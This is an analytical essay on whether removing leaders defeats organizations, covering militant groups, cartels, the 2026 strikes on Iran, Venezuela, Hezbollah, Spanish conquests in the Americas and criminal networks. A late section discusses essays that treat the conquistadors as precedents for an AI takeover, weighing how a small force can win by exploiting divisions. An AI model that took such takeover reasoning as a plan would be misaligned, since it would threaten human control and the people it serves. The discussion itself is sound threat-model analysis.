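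Al-Qaeda in Iraq, which later became the Islamic State, solved that problem after the killing of its founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, in 2006. In the roundtable that Tankel introduces, Craig Whiteside writes that the killing led the group to standardize how it chose leaders. It replaced Zarqawi with a little-known bureaucrat, and its rules gave authority to the office rather than to the person. Jordan predicted that the group would easily find a successor if its later leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, died. After American forces killed him in 2019, the group appointed a man whose real name it did not reveal, and Whiteside notes that none of its outlying provinces renounced their allegiance.

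Rowlands and Kilberg tested the role of structure more directly. They sorted more than 300 groups into four types based on the work of Arquilla and Ronfeldt, adding a "market" type with no formal leadership. Their most detailed analysis gives these results:

| Structure | Example | Risk of ending in a given year | Attacks in the year after losing a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Earth Liberation Front | Nearly 5 points higher than for a bureaucracy | No clear change after a killing or capture |
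| All-channel | Weather Underground | Nearly 5 points higher than for a bureaucracy | Nearly tripled after a killing |
| Hub-and-spoke | Al-Qaeda | About the same as for a bureaucracy | Fell after a killing or capture, in some cases by almost 90% |
| Bureaucracy | Palestine Liberation Organization | – | No clear change after a capture |

The two loosest types of group were the most likely to end, whether or not they had lost a leader. Attacks fell most clearly in hub-and-spoke groups, which have an important leader but lack a bureaucracy's procedures for replacing one. The most vulnerable structure in this analysis therefore depends on a leader without being very hierarchical, so the results do not support a simple contrast between fragile hierarchies and robust networks.

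The evidence for the individual types is thin, however. Rowlands and Kilberg ran many tests on small samples, and some of the results are hard to explain. In bureaucratic groups, for example, a leader's natural or accidental death preceded a drop in attacks of almost 95%, whereas a capture made no clear difference. They also found no reliable evidence, for any of the four types, that removing leaders affected whether groups ended. The apparent exception, the capture of senior commanders in all-channel groups, came entirely from one Colombian paramilitary organization.

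Researchers may also classify the same group differently. Rowlands and Kilberg include Peru's Shining Path among the hub-and-spoke groups, and it accounts for much of the fall in those groups' average number of attacks. Jordan says it had an organized bureaucracy when police captured its founder, Abimael Guzmán, in 1992, and that it withstood the loss. She says it became vulnerable later, as its bureaucracy weakened and it lost popular support. The same arrest thus counts as evidence both that removing the leader of a hub-and-spoke group reduces its attacks and that a bureaucracy can survive without its founder.

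A hidden center, like Aidid's in Somalia, makes classification even harder. Price recalls that before Osama bin Laden's death in 2011, many experts believed al-Qaeda had become decentralized, but documents from his compound indicated that he was still heavily involved in planning attacks. Price considers structure so hard to verify that he recorded only whether a group had one leader or several, which he calls a weak measure. The number of leaders made no significant difference to how long groups lasted, but this is weak evidence about hierarchy, since a strict hierarchy can have two people at the top.

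### Collapse, fragmentation and violence

A group that survives the loss of its leader may still become weaker or more violent. Jordan looked for such changes in three groups that did not collapse. University of Chicago Magazine reports that removing leaders had little effect on the damage the Colombian guerrilla group FARC could do, while Hamas and the Basque separatist group ETA carried out more attacks or deadlier ones. Miller cites Jordan's later finding that Islamist groups were more likely to increase their activity if they had lost leaders. This conflicts with Johnston's finding that violence usually falls. Jordan's comparison is more exposed than Johnston's to the problem of timing, because governments may target groups whose violence is already rising.

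Counts of attacks are also less reliable than they look. Jordan's book counts only five attacks by al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2006, based on claims in the Global Terrorism Database. Whiteside, in Tankel's roundtable, has collected 1,104 statements that the movement released that year, more than 90% of which claimed at least one attack. Johnston took attack counts from the same database as Jordan, as did Rowlands and Kilberg. The database may be adequate for small groups in peaceful countries, but it can miss most of the violence in a large civil war, where the effect of losing a leader matters most. *Introducing the Leadership for the Extreme and Dangerous for Innovative Results (LEADIR)* (Ligon, Logan and Harms, 2025) offers newer data on 280 groups and 295 leaders active between 2008 and 2017. This dataset could help researchers study leaders and groups together, but it is not a new test of decapitation.

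Drug cartels are a reason to count fragmentation separately from collapse. Price makes an exception for them in International Security's *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups*, a summary of his study, writing that removing cartel bosses has done little to reduce the flow of drugs into the United States and has often led to more drugs, more cartels and more violence. Mexico is a prominent example of this fragmentation and violence. The summary gives no figures, and a comparison of violence before and after removals would have the usual problem that governments tend to act when fighting is already getting worse.

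Price argues that a cartel's profits attract new leaders even when the job is extremely dangerous. A cartel mainly needs a leader who can pay its members, whereas a terrorist group needs one who can inspire them. This would make it easy to remove a cartel's leader but hard to put the cartel out of business. Rowlands and Kilberg suggest that potential successors can compete by carrying out attacks, so the struggle to take over may itself cause violence.

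Fragmentation can also distort the statistics. Price treats a group as having ended if two years pass without an attack. If its members form three new groups and keep fighting under other names, a researcher who does not connect them to the old group will record it as having ended. As with the Colombian cartels, whether this is a success depends on whether the government was trying to destroy the organization or stop its activities. Price judges that decapitation has largely failed against governments too, though he wrote long before the 2026 war on Iran.

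Capturing a leader may have political effects that killing one cannot. Rowlands and Kilberg suggest that a captured leader might order followers to reduce their attacks in order to bargain for release. Price found no reliable difference between killing and capturing leaders, but he measured whether groups ended, not whether they negotiated. In *Leadership decapitation in civil war*, Erdoğdu (2025) argues that researchers have concentrated on the military effects and are still far from a consensus. He studies how arrests affect negotiations between governments and insurgents. A captured leader may be able to end a war that would continue if he were dead, but only if his subordinates can receive his orders and are willing to follow them.

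## Recent attacks on state and militia leaders: Iran, Venezuela and Hezbollah

Three recent attacks removed the leaders of organizations much larger than most of those in the statistical studies. Israel killed much of the leadership of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, in 2024. In January 2026 the United States seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, and many of his top commanders. None of the three organizations collapsed. Iran fired back within hours, Venezuela's government has largely done what the US government wants, and Hezbollah mostly stopped fighting for over a year before it resumed.

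### The attack on Iran and the succession

The first strikes killed Khamenei at his compound in Tehran. They also hit a meeting of Iran's defense council, killing the defense minister, the chief of the general staff and the commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful force separate from the regular army. About 50 senior officials have died in the war. In *Why escalation favours Iran*, the political scientist Robert Pape (2026) writes that Iran launched hundreds of ballistic missiles and drones within hours of the first strikes. He counts targets in Israel and at least nine other countries, most of which host American forces.

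Iran's constitution sets out what happens when the supreme leader dies, and by the day after Khamenei's death an interim council of the president, the chief justice and a senior cleric had taken over his duties. Choosing a permanent successor was harder. The Assembly of Experts, an elected body of 88 clerics, reportedly tried five or six times to meet in person before it voted online on March 3. Bombs hit its office in Qom before the count was finished. After objections to the online vote, the Assembly arranged a second session, and on March 9 Iran announced that Khamenei's son Mojtaba had won. *The Militant Republic of Iran* (Sleiman 2026), an analysis for the Institute for the Study of War, names four hardliners who reportedly pressured members to choose him, in some cases by threatening them and their families.

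In the first days, both sides made claims that do not fit later reports. *How Iran's regime maintains its grip on power despite devastating losses*, a Washington Post article by George and Ledur, quotes the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, describing the council that might have chosen a successor as "dead, missing or cowering in bunkers". According to later accounts, the council had voted the day before. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote on March 1 that bombing the capital had no effect on Iran's ability to wage war, but he soon admitted that some units had lost contact with their superiors.

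Independent information was scarce because Iran had almost no internet access. George and Ledur relied partly on anonymous European and Arab officials, who saw no significant defections or uprisings but warned that outsiders can hardly ever predict when such a government will collapse. Such reports can establish that the state survived and kept firing, but they are much weaker evidence about who was giving the orders.

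### Mosaic defense

Iran had prepared for such an attack with a doctrine called *mosaic defense*. The Guards announced it in 2005 under General Mohammad Ali Jafari, one of the four men who later pressed for Mojtaba's election. According to The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026), the Guards reorganized into 31 commands, whose units have their own intelligence, weapons and command systems. They can call on the Basij, a volunteer militia. If orders from Tehran stop, regional commanders can act alone. The Guards had studied American campaigns in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Balkans, where strikes on highly centralized governments often shifted the fighting in the United States' favor within weeks.

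Like Van Riper's forces in Millennium Challenge, the Guards are still a hierarchy, and local commanders need some way to reach their crews. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, told the Financial Times that missile crews might be using field telephones or even messengers because the enemy would intercept radio and cell phone calls (*Military briefing*, 2026).

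Decentralization also had a disadvantage. Araghchi attributed strikes on Oman to a mistake by units that the leadership could not reach directly. He said the units were "independent and somewhat isolated" and were following general instructions given in advance. He had a reason to blame local commanders, since doing so spared the government responsibility for attacking a neighbor. If he was right, though, cutting communications left the units able to fire but harder to correct or stop.

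Iran's mosaic defense doctrine had existed on paper for twenty years by June 2025, when Israel killed many Iranian commanders in the first 48 hours of a twelve-day war. Carvalho and Rego (2026), in *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command*, report that Iran began retaliating on the night of June 13 and launched its twelfth and last wave minutes before the fighting ended. But the doctrine was not enough to prevent its salvos from becoming smaller and less coordinated. Carvalho and Rego attribute this partly to destroyed launchers and partly to the confusion and vacant posts that followed the commanders' deaths.

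They suggest that Israel's 2025 attack took Iran by surprise, whereas the American military buildup before February 2026 gave it time to plan. George and Ledur add that Iran reorganized its forces after the 2025 war because it expected more attacks on its leaders. This would explain why the same doctrine worked better the second time, since advance instructions help only if commanders receive them before communications fail. But other differences between the two wars may also have contributed. Iran had rebuilt much of its missile stock by 2026, and it attacked many more countries that year, some of them much closer than Israel.

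### Rival explanations of Iran's survival

Mosaic defense may explain why Iran could keep firing missiles, but not how the government kept control of the country. One possible reason is that Iran had prepared successors. The officials who spoke to George and Ledur described a "layered system", with several people named to replace each key figure. Iran appointed a caretaker defense minister within two days of his predecessor's death. The Express Tribune's *Lessons from leadership decapitation and Iran's mosaic defense*, a commentary, counts four layers for the top leaders.

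These preparations were incomplete. Khamenei had reportedly named three clerics as possible successors, and his son Mojtaba was not among them. The military command also took months to rebuild. Sharifi reports in *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War* that Mojtaba made six military appointments within 48 hours in August to fill gaps left by the war. Iran therefore relied on its ability to rebuild as well as on redundancy. A ceasefire from April to July also gave it some relief from attack, though both sides often violated it. Iran's recovery does not show that it could have replaced leaders faster than an attacker who never paused could kill them.

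Strong institutions are another explanation. In *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran's regime*, a commentary for the Middle East Institute, Vatanka (2026) argues that the growing power of the Guards matters more than the succession. He sees them as built to operate amid war, disruption and fear. The election supports this, because men from the Guards could still pressure the Assembly only days after losing their commander. The election is weaker evidence that Iran's constitutional procedures are strong, since the same men reportedly bent them to get the result they wanted. Jordan's argument that bureaucracy helps militant groups outlast their leaders seems to apply to the Guards too.

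It may also have mattered that nobody was ready to take over. The government had violently suppressed mass protests in January. A senior Arab official told George and Ledur that American allies in the Gulf had expected Khamenei's death to bring crowds into the streets, but it did not. Police and the Basij kept patrolling. They carry only light weapons, so they could leave their buildings before an airstrike and return afterwards. *Why Decapitation Doesn't Necessarily Defeat a Regime* (Yeganeh, 2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that a coup needs part of the elite to cooperate, and an uprising needs an organized network that can take power.

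Afghanistan in 2001 is a partial comparison. As Pape describes it in *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), the United States spent the first month bombing the Taliban leadership's command sites but failed to kill the top leaders. After American aircraft began supporting the Northern Alliance, an Afghan force already fighting on the ground, the Taliban's front lines collapsed within days. This suggests that a rival army can make a large difference, but it does not show what would have happened if the first strikes had killed the leaders.

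Pape's 1996 book *Bombing to Win* implies that Iran's forces might have kept fighting even without a special doctrine. As Yeganeh summarizes the book, Pape argues that modern war is too complex for any government to direct moment by moment, so commanders in the field must have authority to act in emergencies. Strategic orders can be short, so they can get through by another route if one fails. Even Stalin's high command sent representatives to the front with power to take charge, because leaders in the rear lacked timely information.

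If Pape is right, a state can have highly centralized politics and still have a military that is hard to paralyze. Iran's retaliation on the first night in June 2025, despite its losses, supports this. But ordinary delegation does not explain why its forces seem to have coped better in 2026, after losing even more leaders, so the later preparations probably helped too.

Pape also reverses part of the usual objection to paralysis. In *Hammer and Anvil*, he draws on the 40 air campaigns in his book, from the First World War to 1991, and reports that killing leaders has rarely won political concessions from states. He thinks it sometimes works against nonstate groups, because some of them depend heavily on their leaders. However, he measures whether the enemy gives in, and an enemy can be too disorganized to fight well and still not give in.

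These explanations are compatible and cannot be fully separated in the Iranian case. Delegation and advance instructions best explain the early missile attacks. But these measures could not have prevented a coup, so the loyalty of the security forces and the lack of an organized rival probably did more to keep the government in power.

The speed of Iran's retaliation, which Pape interprets as a sign that command had continued, is also weaker evidence than it looks, because units following advance instructions would have fired even without new orders from Tehran. The ceasefire in April is better evidence of central control, because units need a new message to know that they should stop. State television read out a written statement in Mojtaba's name telling the forces to stop firing for the time being, and large-scale attacks subsided.

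### What Iran lost

Iran survived but suffered heavy losses. Gregory Brew, an analyst at the Eurasia Group, told George and Ledur in the first week that the attackers had destroyed most of the navy and much of Iran's missile stock and production capacity. Iran fired less often after the opening days, though it could still launch heavy bursts. During the April ceasefire, it reportedly could not fully reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil shipments, because it had lost track of some of the mines it had laid.

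The new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, has not appeared in public since the strike that killed his father. Azizi (2026), in *Tehran Games*, writes that the strike also injured Mojtaba and killed his wife and son, and that he communicates only in writing or through deputies. An Iranian official, however, said that the injury happened before the war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Heidari*. In July, Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, reported that Mojtaba had missed the main ceremonies of his father's funeral and had not sent a written message. In December, Foreign Minister Araghchi acknowledged that he had never met Mojtaba but insisted that Mojtaba was in full control, as Israel National News reported in *Iran's Foreign Minister admits he has yet to meet Mojtaba Khamenei* (2026).

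With the leader in hiding, power spread to more people. By July a group of military, clerical and civilian figures was leading decision-making, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026). The attack had apparently made Iran's politics less centralized, at least for a time. Azizi thinks Mojtaba has since been consolidating power. In August Mojtaba put Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Guards in the 1980s, in charge of the Supreme National Security Council, in effect making Rezaei his representative on war and peace.

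The attack also killed people the United States might have negotiated with. Trump said in March that the strikes had killed "most of the people" his government favored as replacements. In June he called the surviving leaders "very rational", but Sleiman thinks the newly powerful commanders are at least as aggressive and uncompromising as their predecessors.

Iran can still negotiate, but it is unclear how reliably it can carry out an agreement. On June 17 its president and Trump signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to reach a final settlement. Fighting resumed on July 8, but because both sides had attacked, this does not show that Tehran could not control its forces. Talks continued, and the United States demanded that Iran publicly promise not to attack ships, according to The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026). In August, Tehran rejected a new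 ceasefire, according to Hilotin's *Iran rejects new ceasefire, demands permanent end to conflict*. Elwelly and Alashray's *Iran war diplomacy turns toward reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that Tehran agreed later that month to list its conditions for restoring normal traffic through the Strait of Hormuz.

By October the list had seven conditions, as The National reported in *Iran says Strait of Hormuz will not reopen* (2026). They include an end to fighting on all regional fronts, the release of frozen Iranian assets and the lifting of the American naval blockade, and Rezaei was still insisting on them on November 30. As of early December 2026, the strait was still closed and the blockade still in place. Qatar was trying to restart peace talks, according to Euronews' *Iran orders Hormuz shut 'further' as Qatar seeks to revive peace talks* (2026). A government that can hold the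 same position for two months and choose someone to present it is not paralyzed. The events so far do not show whether it could make every unit honor a settlement.

### Venezuela and Hezbollah

In Venezuela, the United States got much more of what it wanted. Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice president, took over the existing state, and Yeganeh writes that she has put up only token resistance to American demands. The attack succeeded in coercing the government but did not paralyze it, and Rodríguez could comply only because the government still worked.

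Both Iran and Venezuela kept their states after losing a leader, so the number of centers does not by itself explain why one resisted and the other mostly gave in. Yeganeh argues that removing a leader wins concessions only if the successor judges the consequences of resisting differently. Mojtaba had lost much of his family in the attack and vowed revenge, and Iran could pressure the rest of the world by closing the strait. Rodríguez had less reason to seek revenge and no comparable leverage. These differences plausibly explain the outcomes, but the two countries differ in too many ways to tell which differences mattered. After an American drone killed the Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour, in 2016, the group replaced him, kept fighting and returned to power in 2021.

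Hezbollah shows that a group can also survive the loss of its leaders, stop fighting, and resume later. In September 2024 Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and soon afterwards his expected successor. Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire that November and stayed out of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, but in March 2026 it began fighting again in support of Iran. The Soufan Center cites a Reuters report that Hezbollah's elite Radwan force had moved to the border to block Israeli tanks.

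The Greek newspaper To Vima credits this recovery to decentralization like Iran's. It says field units had trained to operate without orders from Beirut, and local commanders had objectives assigned for weeks ahead. It cites no sources for this, and local autonomy does not explain why the units were mostly quiet for more than a year. They may have been too weak to fight, since Israel had also invaded southern Lebanon and destroyed many of their weapons. Or the surviving leaders may have decided to wait and rebuild, in which case the long pause would be evidence that they still controlled their forces.

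## Historical conquests of empires and of peoples without central rule

The Spanish conquest of the Americas is often used to argue that paralysis works only on centralized targets. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Peoples without a central ruler often held out much longer, among them the Mapuche of southern Chile, the Chichimeca of northern Mexico, and the Apache and Comanche farther north. *The Starfish and the Spider* compares the Aztecs with the Apache, and Hennessy's *The Nature of the Conquest and the Conquistadors* (1993) draws a similar contrast between farming empires and nomads. The contrast is broadly accurate, but the degree of centralization explains only part of it.

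### The capture of the Inca Empire

The Inca Empire had perhaps 10 million inhabitants (Lakeman, 2025, *Conquest of the Incas*). It was already in trouble when Pizarro arrived. In the 1520s an epidemic, which a Macmillan textbook describes as possibly smallpox, had killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir. Two of his other sons then fought a civil war. One of them, Atahualpa, had only just won it when he agreed to meet Pizarro in the town of Cajamarca.

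Pizarro's men ambushed Atahualpa's escort and took him prisoner. The Inca army nearby did not attack, perhaps because it feared for his life. For months Atahualpa gave orders from captivity, and his subjects delivered an enormous ransom in gold. Pizarro executed him in 1533, took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of local allies, and then ruled through puppet emperors.

By capturing Atahualpa, Pizarro took over the Inca hierarchy more than he paralyzed it. Its members went on obeying their emperor and collected his ransom, which they would not have done if the government had stopped working. The United States similarly benefited in 2026 from a Venezuelan state that still functioned.

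The second puppet, Manco Inca, escaped and rebelled in 1536. He wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco, and in 1537 he founded a smaller Inca state at Vilcabamba, in remote, forested mountains. Spaniards killed him in 1544. His son Sayri Túpac succeeded him and later made terms with the Spanish, but another son, Titu Cusi, kept the state going and signed a treaty with Spain in 1566. The viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, did not conquer Vilcabamba until 1572. His men hunted down the last emperor, Túpac Amaru, and executed him.

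Vilcabamba was a monarchy like the empire before it, yet it outlasted the killing of its founder by 28 years. It was small and hard to reach, and it had heirs ready to rule. Having a single ruler cannot by itself explain why the empire fell so quickly in 1532 and 1533. The evidence about those years is also poor. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books, Dyck (2024) notes that few people at the time recorded the last days of Inca rule. Most of the printed accounts came from Spaniards who had not taken part.

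### Why the Aztecs lost

Cortés also took an emperor hostage, but in Mexico the tactic failed. Cortés ruled the capital, Tenochtitlan, through Moctezuma until its people rebelled in 1520. Moctezuma died during the revolt, and the Aztecs drove the Spanish out with heavy losses. They fought more effectively after his death than they had while he was a prisoner.

Cortés returned with a much larger army. According to AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an essay by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 indigenous allies took part in the final assault in 1521. Smallpox had struck before the assault.

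The historian Matthew Restall attributes most of the outcome of the Spanish conquests to disease, divisions among indigenous peoples, and steel swords. In an extract from his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, published in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), he judges that Cortés and Pizarro would very probably have failed if any one of these had been missing. Swords allowed small Spanish forces to hold out until their allies could rescue them.

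Divisions among Indigenous peoples are the most relevant factor here. SuperSummary's study guide to *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* explains that people identified with their own community or city-state, so the Aztec Empire's subjects had little reason to defend it. The empire had a center, but many of the people who paid tribute to that center resented it. Dyck reports that newer histories treat groups such as the Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, as pursuing their own political goals. On this account, Tenochtitlan fell largely because a coalition of its neighbors besieged it, and such a coalition might have defeated a less centralized enemy too.

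### How the Mapuche held out

The Mapuche lived in groups of extended families, each under its own headman. Disi Pavlic's *Explaining outcomes of asymmetric conflicts revisited* describes how the Spanish entered Chile in 1536 and at first won easily. The Mapuche sent thousands of warriors into battle at once, in eye-catching but impractical dress, and valued displays of bravery and single combat. They lost 3,000 men at the Battle of Andalién. The Spanish put some 20,000 people to work in gold mines, and epidemics killed up to 80% of the population.

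Over the following decades, the Mapuche began attacking in small squadrons that relieved one another, laying ambushes, riding captured or traded horses, and building forts. When the Spanish burned their crops, the Mapuche planted small, scattered fields in remote mountain valleys, relied more on cattle, and switched from maize to wheat, which they could harvest sooner. In terms of the regrowth models, they reduced their losses and replaced them faster.

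In December 1598, at Curalaba, Mapuche warriors found the Spanish governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, camping without a sentry and killed him. A general uprising followed, in which Spain lost more than half its settlements in Chile. The Mapuche had killed the colony's highest official once before. The colony survived both deaths because the Spanish could appoint another governor. The uprising did far more damage than the governor's death alone could have, though his death helped set it off.

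Spain responded with the only permanent army in its American empire. The annual subsidy for the war rose from 82,500 pesos in 1600 to 293,000 in 1606. Even so, Spain did not reconquer the lost territory, and by the mid-1600s the Bío-Bío River had become the frontier. The Mapuche remained independent until 1883.

According to Disi Pavlic, the classical explanation for such differences is that hierarchical societies are easier to conquer because an invader can eliminate or absorb their elites. He objects that most tribal societies also failed to resist Spain. He thinks the Mapuche won because they adopted guerrilla warfare and the Spanish could not tell fighters from everyone else. Spanish brutality made this problem worse by turning almost the whole population against Spain.

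The Mapuche were also better organized than the word "decentralized" suggests. In wartime they could elect a common commander, called a *toqui*, and Disi Pavlic cites research on a network of military alliances that had few parallels on the continent. The closest was among the Comanche. Such peoples had no permanent leader to remove, but their ability to unite for a campaign may have mattered as much.

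### Decentralized neighbors who lost

The Picunche and Promaucae of central Chile, just north of the Mapuche, also had no central ruler and faced the same invaders. *Lonkos, Curakas and Zupais* (Leon 1992) describes how their resistance collapsed within about four years.

They had already resisted the Inca from hilltop forts, and in 1536 a first Spanish expedition turned back. They used the same methods against Pedro de Valdivia, who arrived with 156 men in 1541, and fortified at least 18 positions. They also stopped sowing crops, hoping that hunger would drive the Spanish out. But Valdivia's men had come to settle. They were cut off from Peru and close to starvation, so they sent out mounted raiding parties every ten to fifteen days to find hidden food, and captured forts where the defenders had gathered their supplies and families.

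The defenders were running out of food themselves. Feeding garrisons and building walls used up labor that they needed for farming and gathering. Horses gave the Spanish greater mobility, and no one among the defenders had the authority to move warriors and supplies between the forts. Leon concludes that organization by extended families was enough for guerrilla warfare but could not sustain fixed fronts. In 1545 resistance collapsed, and thousands of survivors fled south, where some strengthened the armies still fighting Spain.

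This people had no center, but they gave the attacker valuable targets by storing food in forts. Their open valleys also suited cavalry better than the forests farther south did. It is therefore hard to say how much of the difference came from tactics. Leon also warns that, to impress the Crown, the conquerors exaggerated how easily they had won, and that few of the defeated were left to correct them.

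A list that includes such cases looks less tidy than the usual one:

| People | Political organization | Main period of resistance | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aztecs | Emperor over tribute-paying cities | 1519–1521 | Siege by Spanish and indigenous forces |
| Inca | Emperor and provincial officials | 1532–1572 | Puppet rulers, then the conquest of Vilcabamba |
| Picunche and Promaucae | Local chiefs | 1541–1545 | Hunger, raids and flight |
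| Maya of Yucatán | Several small states | About 40 years | Spanish victory in a guerrilla war |
| Chichimeca | Nomadic bands | About 40 years from 1550 | Conciliation |
| Mapuche | Family groups with elected war leaders | 1536–1883, with long periods of peace | Conquest by Chile and Argentina |
| Comanche | Independent bands | Until 1875 | Surrender to the US Army |
| Apache | Independent bands | Until 1886 | Surrender to the US Army |

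The war against the Inca lasted about a year if it ended with the fall of Cuzco, but about as long as the war against the Chichimeca if it ended in 1572. The table is still not a fair sample, because historians remember peoples who resisted for centuries better than the many small groups who disappeared quickly.

### What made an empire worth conquering

Spain also had more to gain from the empires. Hennessy writes that they had gold, silver, and dense populations already used to paying tribute. Leon adds that people in Mexico and Peru already knew forced labor and military service, so Spanish institutions could replace some of the old ones. Garfias and Sellars (2017) write that Spain quickly established control in Mexico through the *encomienda*, which gave elites the right to extract taxes and labor from the local population.

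Conquering nomads brought no such income. Hennessy notes that colonists often could not tell who held power among the nomads and so found it hard to negotiate. The Aztecs had also failed to subdue the Chichimeca, and the Inca had failed in the forests of the upper Amazon. Spain fought the Chichimeca for decades mainly because they threatened the silver mines of Zacatecas. Some of these peoples may have stayed free because their land was hard to conquer and not worth the expense, which would also help explain why no large state had formed there.

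Horses helped the Spanish at first, but the Mapuche and the peoples of northern Mexico became harder to defeat once they had horses of their own, because they could raid and escape as quickly as their enemies. Disease cannot easily explain why the Mapuche outlasted the Inca, since both suffered terrible epidemics. But it may have done more political damage to the Inca, because the deaths of two men at the top led to a civil war.

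Comparative research supports the idea that an existing state is easier for a conqueror to use. *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (Gerring, Ziblatt and colleagues, 2011) argues that the more centralized a subordinate territory already is, the more likely the dominant power is to rule it indirectly, leaving authority with local rulers. The paper tests this on colonial empires and modern states. The conqueror's habits also matter. Carl Müller-Crepon, whose research is summarized in PoliSciData's *How Empire Type and Precolonial Power Shaped Local Rule in Africa*, finds that British administrations in Africa tended to rule indirectly, while French ones more often displaced hereditary rulers.

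Both studies concern how empires governed after conquest, so they do not show that centralized societies were easier to defeat. A strong state might be more convenient to govern after conquest even if it is harder to beat in war.

### How states subdued peoples without a center

No state needed a central target to defeat the peoples who had held out. The Spanish ended the Chichimeca war by conciliation after forty years of fighting had failed. The US Army attacked what the Comanche bands needed to live. In 1874 soldiers captured a large herd of horses at Palo Duro Canyon in Texas and shot about a thousand of them, while commercial hunters were killing off the bison. The last large free bands surrendered the next year. The army also recruited Apache scouts to track the Apache who were still fighting, and Geronimo, the best known of their last war leaders, surrendered in 1886.

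Chile occupied Mapuche territory between 1861 and 1883 through military campaigns, settlement and agreements with individual leaders, some of whom fought on Chile's side. Hennessy thinks that repeating rifles and revolvers finally gave the conquerors the advantage on these frontiers. Afterwards, according to TheCollector's *The Origins of the Mapuche, Chile's Largest Indigenous Group*, the surviving Mapuche had to live on reservations covering 6% of their ancestral land.

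Facing many independent groups even helped attackers in some ways, because each group could make a separate peace or join the attackers. These peoples' main protection was that conquering them was slow and expensive. That protection weakened once their enemies had better weapons, more settlers and a stronger desire for the land.

### The conquistadors as precedents for an AI takeover

Kokotajlo uses the conquests to challenge the view that an AI could take over the world only if it were stronger than the rest of the world combined. Cortés and Pizarro had a tiny share of the resources of the empires they attacked, knew little about them in advance and also fought rival Spaniards. His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his opponents had more cannons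 than he did. Kokotajlo concludes that modest advantages in technology, strategy and diplomacy are sometimes enough.

In the discussion below the essay, Matthew Barnett objected that disease was the main cause of the American conquests. He argued that an epidemic that kills most of a population can also destroy its ability to coordinate, leaving the survivors much weaker than one would expect from their numbers. Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's victories and that Cortés had won important allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs. He added a caveat limiting his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that further reading had not changed his overall opinion.

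Kokotajlo's reply about Afonso is only partly convincing, because Afonso took ports rather than whole empires and had better ships than his opponents. Kokotajlo also denies that the conquistadors had many failures for each success, whereas Restall writes that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. Restall's account makes any single takeover attempt look less likely to succeed, but a few real cases are enough to show that a small force can occasionally do it. Those cases depended on tens of thousands of local allies, so they are better evidence of what a small force can do by exploiting divisions than of what it can do alone.

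Another commenter suggested that the Inca were used to winning open battles and "reacted as an empire" when only irregular warfare or sieges could have worked. The Mapuche's later success fits this suggestion, although irregular warfare failed for the Picunche and Promaucae.

The essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, which also compares an AI takeover to the defeat of the Aztecs, goes further, arguing that once an AI has defeated governments and armies, individual people will offer almost no resistance. Manco's rebellion began three years after Cuzco fell, and the Mapuche resisted without a state. But both had organized communities behind them and faced an enemy that wanted living workers and had to pay for every campaign. An attacker with no use for the population and no such costs would have less reason to stop at a frontier.

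## Criminal networks and leaderless movements: survival and the ability to act

The peoples who held out against Spain left few records of how they replaced their losses or settled their disputes. Criminal networks and protest movements are easier to study because police keep files on who works with whom, online drug markets leave a trail of payments, and political scientists have compared hundreds of uprisings. These sources give much stronger evidence that dispersed groups replace their losses than that the survivors can still resist effectively.

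### Simulated arrests in Dutch drug networks

In *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption* (2014), Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot used Dutch police intelligence to map a network that grew and sold cannabis. This business needs people with different skills, such as wiring a building, tending the plants and selling the crop. They simulated removing people by various rules, for instance starting with those who had the most contacts or did a particular job. After each removal in the simulation, the remaining members looked for someone who could do the missing job.

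The network often became more efficient after such attacks. The search for replacements created new direct links, so members could reach each other through fewer intermediaries. But more members also knew each other, so a later arrest could expose more of them. Duijn and colleagues concluded that police should intervene early, before a network has time to organize, and should expect a long campaign.

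*The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025) presents a model built from Dutch police intelligence covering 2006 to 2023. Simulated criminals weigh the gains from working with people who have other skills against the risk of detection, and they can add or drop contacts or give up crime. Arresting brokers, who connect people with no other link to each other, reduced crime more than any other arrest strategy, but the effect wore off. After random arrests, many networks returned to their earlier state. Arrests aimed at particular roles raised crime about as often as they lowered it. Sometimes crime increased while the number of links fell, which would make the network harder for police to observe.

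Both models predict recovery, but they differ on whether the survivors become easier or harder to find. In the 2014 model, survivors fill vacancies by making new links. In the newer one, they can also cut links that have become too dangerous. Diviák simulated nine disruptions of a real street gang in *Structural Resilience and Recovery of a Criminal Network After Disruption*, and warns that recovery may make a network more cohesive, which is closer to the older view.

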